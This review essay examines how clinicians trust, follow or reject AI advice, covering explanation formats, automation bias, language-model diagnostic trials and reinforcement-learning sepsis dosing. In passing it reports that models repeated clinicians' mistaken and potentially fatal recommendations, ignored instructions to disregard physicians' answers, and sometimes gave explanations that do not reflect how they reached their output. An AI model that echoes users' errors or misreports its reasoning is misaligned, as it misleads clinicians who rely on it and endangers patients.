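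A physician's colleagues can discourage her from using a tool even if she trusts it. For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to evaluate a fictional physician managing a patient's diabetes. The physician used AI as the main decision tool, used it to verify a decision, or did not use it. According to Medical Economics (2025), Dai was surprised that peers can see doctors who use AI for medical decisions as less capable. Some physicians may therefore avoid a tool, or keep quiet about using it, for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

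### An explanation that changed nothing

Clinicians, researchers and regulators have called for AI tools to explain their advice. The usual argument is that explanations should produce calibrated trust, because they let a physician see whether the tool's reasoning about her patient is sensible and follow or override its advice accordingly.

An early test with physicians was discouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors advice from the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The system was trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor based on each patient's group.

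Each doctor used a computer to choose doses for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For some patients, the doctor saw only the clinical data. For others, the screen also showed the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

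| Information added to the clinical data | Average difference in fluid dose (ml an hour) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg a minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured against the doses doctors chose with the clinical data alone. The AI suggestion had a statistically significant effect with or without an explanation, and the explanation added nothing to it. Seeing other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect. The figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much the information altered prescribing, not how far doctors moved towards the advice.

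The explanation was rather poor. It listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled the average member of their group. This gave the doctor some idea of why the AI had put the patient in that group, but no reason to think the suggested dose was right for people in it. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this kind of explanation, which was in common use, but weaker evidence against explanations in general. It also could not test whether the explanation improved anyone's judgement, because sepsis dosing has no agreed reference standard.

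Doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and neither these ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that asks physicians which of two explanation designs they find more helpful may therefore learn very little about which one will influence their decisions.

### Persuasion and calibration

To produce calibrated trust, an explanation has to help physicians both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and it can easily do only one of these. A 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Some saw local explanations, which marked the relevant part of the image, and others saw global ones, which showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were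 accurate 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were accurate 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

Local explanations could still be the better choice. They raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures they would increase overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. But when the AI was wrong, physicians were still wrong about three times in four, and this is when explanations are supposed to help. Nagendran and colleagues mention a similar failure in an earlier study of antidepressant choice, where explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

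Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) suggest in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that this is because common explanation methods don't give physicians anything they can verify. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, and Shapley values attribute a share of the prediction to each input, such as the patient's age. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung learns that this area influenced the output, but she still has to determine whether it contains a tumour.

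### Explanation formats in radiology

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which a physician can compare with what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without help. The others received output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

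Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists judge when the model was right. The table gives the share of radiologists' diagnoses that matched the model's, using the top diagnosis where the model gave a list.

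| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The list does look harmful. Radiologists who saw it matched a wrong first diagnosis in most cases, perhaps because five named options seemed to cover everything worth considering. But reading the model's reasoning made radiologists no better at catching its errors. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it about as often as those who had seen the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, 94.0% still agreed with the diagnosis, which suggests they were not checking the argument.

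Much of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. For radiologists who follow the model, that extra correct answer could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were accurate 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

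They object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference, and an analysis that included all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was correct still favoured the reasoning. So the format may well matter, but the experiment is not strong evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps radiologists detect its mistakes. As in the sepsis experiment, physicians' opinions were not a reliable guide to the formats' effects, since they found the formats about equally helpful.

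### Visible reasoning and searches

A newer kind of explanation shows the physician what a model looked up. Agentic models can search guidelines, run clinical calculators and examine parts of an image before they answer, and some display these steps. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The model first selects adenosine, the standard drug, then searches for whether it is safe for patients with asthma, finds a guideline that warns against it and recommends verapamil instead. A physician can check this explanation by opening the guideline and asking the patient about her asthma, which she couldn't do with the list of five measurements.

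Three physicians compared this kind of trace from OpenAI's o3 model with the same model's reasoning without tools. They preferred the agentic trace in 84.1% of 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines (44.9% of these preferences). When they rejected a trace, it was most often because the model had repeatedly searched and criticised itself without making progress.

The physicians also ranked the final answers of three models by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the agentic model first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right and in 49 of the 205 it got wrong. Yan and colleagues treat the 49 as over-reliance, which is probably too harsh. Physicians had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong, so ranking a wrong answer first doesn't mean they would have acted on it. Nor do the 105 cases show that the traces helped, since the physicians may have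 known the answers already. The agentic model was also right more often than the version without tools (35% against about 22%), so physicians may have preferred it because its conclusions were better.

A trace can also mislead a physician about how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations sometimes don't describe what actually produced the output. A search result is safer in this respect, because the guideline exists regardless of how the model used it. But physicians may not see the searches. Yan and colleagues had to use an older model because newer ones hide these steps from the user.

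Experiments outside medicine give further reason for doubt. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people an AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, and much of the increase was on questions the AI got wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and physicians may respond differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* cites an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of AI in dermatology whose title reports "divergent impacts" of explanations on clinicians and lay people. Nagendran and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-radiologist physicians but not of radiologists.

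### Reliability on similar cases

A tool can show the physician how often it has been right about similar patients instead of explaining its advice. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Participants made better decisions even though they did not report understanding the system any better.

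For the dosing tool described earlier, this is the difference between telling a physician that the tool is right for 87% of patients and telling her that it was right for 11 of the last 20 with kidney failure. Only the second figure gives her a reason to use her own judgement. In Lee and See's terms, it is performance information specific enough to give her trust some resolution. The result is promising, but Gurney and colleagues refer to participants rather than physicians in their summary, and physicians on a ward may not respond in the same way.

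The more closely earlier cases have to resemble the current patient, the fewer there are, and the less certain any estimate of the tool's accuracy becomes. If a tool was right for 11 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. If the tool groups patients by kidney function, physicians will not see from those groups that it does badly with pregnant women.

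A designer could go further and have the tool withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) questions whether physicians will then decide as they would have without any tool, as developers often assume. A physician who knows that the tool has withheld advice might think that the case is unusually difficult, or that the tool found nothing to worry about. Designers can also keep the advice and try to get physicians to scrutinise it more, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians.

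No one can report how often a tool has been right about similar patients without a way to establish when it was right. A biopsy can later confirm a diagnosis, but fluid doses in sepsis and decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment have no agreed reference standard.

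## Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

A diagnosis often has a reference standard, so researchers can give physicians advice they know to be right or wrong and see whether the physicians follow it. They have found physicians following wrong advice and refusing right advice, sometimes in the same experiment. Hospitals usually rely on physicians to catch a tool's mistakes, which assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that they don't always do so.

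### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A radiologist shows automation bias if she reports an aneurysm because the software marked one, even though the scan shows a normal blood vessel. She also shows it if she misses something because the software marked nothing and she stopped looking too early.

One proposed cause is anchoring. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to that number. A physician who reads "pneumonia, 85%" before she looks at an X-ray may search the image for signs of pneumonia and pay less attention to the heart.

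Following advice also saves effort. A researcher named Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that "the cognitive cost of disagreeing with" a fluent AI system on a busy shift "is considerable." An eye-tracking study fits this explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists looked less often and more briefly when the AI had wrongly marked a mammogram as clear, and the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%.

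A physician may also check less carefully because they feel that a mistake would be partly the tool's fault. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who studies automation bias, told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce the bias. Fear of lawsuits may lead a physician to follow the advice or to reject it.

Overconfidence is an obvious cause of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. A physician who is right 75% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time will see no reason to follow the advice of a tool that is right 85% of the time.

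People also seem to judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People may dismiss a colleague's error as a one-time lapse but expect a program to repeat its mistake. That expectation is sometimes fair, because many programs make the same mistake whenever they receive the same data.

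The evidence on algorithm aversion among physicians is mixed. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 reports that roughly 75% of studies find algorithm aversion and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. But the palliative care clinicians studied by Bruun and colleagues gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a supposed colleague, and internists in a later experiment treated the two alike.

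The same physician can easily make both errors, following wrong advice and refusing right advice. Suppose she disagrees with a tool about 40 patients, and the tool is right about 24 of them. She feels sure of her own answer for 20 patients and unsure for the other 20, but her confidence is unrelated to who is right, so the tool is right about 12 patients in each group. If she keeps her answer when she feels sure and switches when she doesn't, she refuses right advice 12 times and follows wrong advice 8 times. Persuading her to trust the tool more would make her refuse right advice less often but follow wrong advice more often.

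*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. In two of them, less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

### Radiologists and false suggestions

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

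| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The less experienced groups scored lower than that, and even the very experienced radiologists scored only slightly higher.

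The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. At every level of experience, they gave a wrong answer about one time in five when the suggestion was right, which means they must have departed from it. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions but were not noticeably more or less likely to accept right ones.

A weakness of the experiment is that Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and did not compare either with unaided reading. Some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been difficult images that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

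In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. The false marks influenced some readers' judgments, but nine readers are too few to establish how much experience protects against this.

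There is some evidence of the same pattern outside radiology. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas the explanation itself may help convince a novice.

Experts might also reject more wrong advice because they reject more advice of every kind, without being any better at recognising errors. In five of the ten relevant studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts agreed with the AI less often than nonexperts, and in the other five there was no clear difference. A general resistance to advice does not explain the mammography result, because the very experienced radiologists accepted right suggestions about as often as everyone else.

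### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and physicians might expect training to help them recognise when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

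Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the tests they proposed.

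Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% of the time with planted errors. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

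Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because the physicians who received bad advice on three cases also missed the good advice that the others received on those cases. They might have scored lower even if they had ignored the model. The trial had no third group working without the model, so it can't show how much of the gap came from following errors and how much from lacking help. It does show that bad advice was still harmful after 20 hours of training, even though the physicians were free to ignore the model.

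In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues then tested a way to warn physicians. Seventy-two physicians with at least ten hours of training evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

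The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain if it holds up, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it marked which cases to worry about, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

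Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers inserted them into advice from a capable model that might otherwise have been right, and another capable model would probably disagree with the altered version. When a model makes a mistake by itself, perhaps because the medical literature is misleading, models trained on much the same literature may make it too, and the physician would then see a green light instead of a warning.

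### Patients who contradict the classification

Physicians in these experiments didn't find out whether they had been right. In practice, they often see what happens to their patients, which might expose a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

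At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the right answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | True effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
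| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The labels had large effects on treatment (0.91 and 0.95 standard deviations) and somewhat smaller effects on the ratings (about 0.7 in both experiments). The physicians in the first experiment also withheld a good drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, roughly seven more of these patients would have recovered if they had been given the drug.

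By following the AI's labels, the physicians produced evidence that seemed to confirm the labels. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. At those rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Anyone who counted only recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference arose entirely because more patients in the first group received the drug. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, or treat more of the patients the AI had advised against treating.

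In the second experiment, the total number of recoveries was about the same in both groups, but physicians in the highly sensitive group would have seen a treated patient recover about 16 times, compared with about 8 times in the other group. People tend to credit a treatment when they often see recovery follow it, even if patients recover just as often without it. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion, which would explain why physicians who gave more of the useless drug also rated it as more effective.

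In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this particular AI's reliability significantly predicted how much they followed the labels.

It isn't clear that the physicians were misled because the labels came from a machine. The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, and an earlier study by the same team found a similar effect in members of the public without presenting the classification as AI-based. The physicians may have followed the labels as they would have followed any official classification. Relying on the labels at first was also quite sensible, since the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no other information about the patient. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because after seeing 60 outcomes they still rated a useless drug at 67.6 for one of the groups.

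Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians in real practice would know the patient's history and other illnesses, and could choose from more than two actions. They recruited participants online and relied on self-reports that they were doctors.

### A model that did better without the physician

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%.

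Some of the physicians probably rejected good advice, as people often conclude from this result, but the trial could not measure how often, because many may never have seen the advice that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and gave the model the whole case, while the physicians wrote their own prompts with little time and may have asked narrower questions. For example, a physician who asks GPT-4 for the causes of a purple rash gets a list of causes, not a diagnosis of the case that she could accept or override.

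Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues studied the refusal of advice more directly, in a chest X-ray experiment whose first results they released in 2023. The AI gave each radiologist the probability of a disease rather than a prompt that could be right or wrong. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a later talk in which Rajpurkar said that the study included 227 radiologists and that the AI was better than 78% of them at separating patients with a disease from those without it. Giving the radiologists the AI's output still did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave it too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

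Probability theory provides a standard for how much weight to give advice. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is nine times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the output is independent of what she has already seen, she should multiply her odds by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. If she gives the output half its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9. That gives 3 to 4, or 43%, and she may send home a patient she should treat.

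But the output is rarely independent of the radiologist's own reading. If it largely reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, the right multiplier is smaller than 9, and using the full 9 counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists tended to overlook this overlap while also underweighting the AI. These errors can push the same radiologist in opposite directions, and which has the larger effect depends on the case. Rajpurkar said that the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and that its uncertain advice made radiologists perform worse.

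### Why some trials find gains

Later trials have been more encouraging about language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then produce a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the system when they went first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores.

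The simplest explanation is that these physicians pasted in the whole case and so saw a full answer. Everett and colleagues credit the tailored system, noting that the AI alone had done about as well in the earlier trial. Their explanation is plausible, but their trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and its participants had more experience with such models than physicians had a year earlier.

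The type of question may matter too. In a trial that began at the same time as Goh's and used the same model, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher on a marking scheme that experts had agreed on. An answer about management can earn marks for each sensible consideration it includes, and a language model is good at supplying them. A physician can add one to her plan without giving up anything she believes, whereas accepting a new diagnosis usually means admitting that her own was wrong.

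A tool can also look better because the physicians in the comparison group had less help than usual. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. But the unaided physicians could not look anything up, as they normally would, and the difference in first-choice diagnoses was inconclusive. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the tool.

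One study measured the harm from wrong advice better than usual. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but physicians saw them in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have attributed the whole 55.8% to automation bias, although physicians would often have made the same mistake by themselves. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

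The evidence for gains in medical imaging comes from much larger trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which breast screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. He also cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks suspicious spots during colonoscopy raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A physician can check a marked spot in seconds, and a false mark usually requires only a second look. In the Swedish trial, the software also helped decide which mammograms needed two readers, so the result is not purely an effect of advice.

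Sánchez concludes that AI improves physicians' performance in detection tasks of this kind but not in open-ended diagnosis. The claim about diagnosis seems too strong, since it depends on the trial by Goh and colleagues alone, and the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests otherwise. A safer conclusion is that physicians often do better with a good tool than without it, but seldom better than the tool alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

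Few of these findings come from real practice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, and only 2 took place in real clinical settings. They mention two algorithmic tools used in practice, one for preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and one for emergency triage. In both cases, clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change.

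*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in January 2026, examined whether physicians in real consultations copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had received the assessments from those of physicians who had not. It did hardly better than guessing, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the assessments. This result is reassuring about copying, but the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot when it was right.

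### Whose judgement comes first

There is only weak evidence for having physicians commit to an answer before they see the advice, a remedy that would make sense if anchoring causes automation bias. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The only study in the review by Jackson and colleagues that examined order also favoured showing the advice first.

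These results make sense if the advice is good, because anchoring on an answer that is usually right improves the average score, and physicians who have committed to their own answer may be reluctant to give it up. With a worse tool, the same anchoring would do harm. Among the physicians in Everett's trial who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

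Whether the physician or the AI goes first can also affect the advice. In Everett's trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to disregard these answers in its own analysis, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The trial therefore compared physicians who received an independent opinion with physicians who received one that often repeated their own diagnoses. It provides little evidence about what would happen if physicians wrote down their answers first and kept them from the AI.

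Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used 61 published cases to measure this effect in 21 configurations of eight language models. When given a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it themselves. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning was almost unaffected. Good reasoning from a clinician made the models more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 points on average, but some of this gain was probably copying, since the clinician's list contained the answer.

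GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's mistaken next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. The researchers tried telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered much of their lost accuracy.

A second opinion from a model is worth much less if the model repeats the physician's own view. Suppose a physician is wrong about 20 patients in 100, and a model working independently would be right about 18 of those 20. Its disagreement gives her 18 chances to correct herself. If the model instead repeats her mistake for half of the 20, she has at most 10 chances, and for the other 10 patients her wrong diagnosis appears to be confirmed. She can avoid this by committing to her answer first and giving the model only the facts of the case.

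A physician who makes her own judgment before seeing the advice may still not weigh that advice carefully. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their reading. When they changed a category, they said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI. A resident can check an overlooked finding by looking at the mammogram again, but she has no similar way to check confidence that comes from the AI's agreement.

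### Training

The usual proposal for both problems is to teach physicians more about AI. Qazi's 2025 trial shows that trained physicians can still make mistakes, but it doesn't show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. The participants lost 14 points, and untrained physicians might have lost more. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

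Jackson and colleagues found that educational interventions had not affected clinicians' trust in AI, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their performance with it or harmed it. Only a few studies had examined this, and general knowledge of how AI works may be the wrong thing to teach. A radiologist can understand neural networks without knowing that a particular product mistakes a certain bend in an artery for an aneurysm.

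Practice with the particular tool, including its mistakes, seems more promising. Dratsch's radiologists saw only correct suggestions in their ten practice cases. Jackson and colleagues recommend studying what happens when clinicians receive feedback on their performance with a tool, which none of the 45 studies had done. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that such feedback needs careful design. Their physicians learned every patient's outcome, but gave the drug to nearly everyone labelled highly sensitive, so they rarely saw how those patients did without it. Unlike hospital records, a training exercise with simulated patients could show physicians how the same patient would do with and without the drug.

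## Treatment choices with no agreed right answer

Unlike many diagnoses, fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis have no reference standard. Many patients with sepsis have blood pressure too low to supply their organs. Intravenous fluid and vasopressors both raise it, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, physicians aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. How to balance fluid and vasopressors remains in dispute, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

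Physicians given the same facts choose very different doses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), intensive care physicians at a simulated bedside chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 217 ml an hour from the mean dose for the same patient. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues on complex sepsis, physicians working without a tool chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient, from lists of 14 to 16.

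### How a tool learns doses from past records

The best-known attempt to learn better doses is the AI Clinician, whose advice Nagendran and colleagues used in their 2023 test of explanations. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it using reinforcement learning, a method for learning a series of decisions from their eventual outcome. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), they argued that current dosing probably harms some patients.

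They cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, the patient belonged to one of the system's 750 groups, called states, and received one of 25 treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The records show how often patients in a given state who received a given treatment moved to each other state, recovered or died. Survival was worth +100 and death −100. Leaving aside a discount for delay, the value of a treatment is the average value of the states it leads to:

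value of treatment = sum of (probability of moving to a state × value of that state)

Suppose treatment A moves 80% of patients to an improved state worth 70 and 20% to a worse state worth −20. Its value is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × (−20), or 52. If treatment B moves 60% to the improved state and 40% to the worse one, its value is 34, and the tool recommends A.

But the value of the improved state depends on how physicians treat patients once they reach it. The algorithm therefore starts with a provisional treatment for every state and calculates each state's value. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeats both steps until no treatment changes. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every state.

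Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they chose 90-day survival as their tool's goal because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output today can make patients more likely to die later. This gives it an advantage over a tool that aims only to improve such short-term measures.

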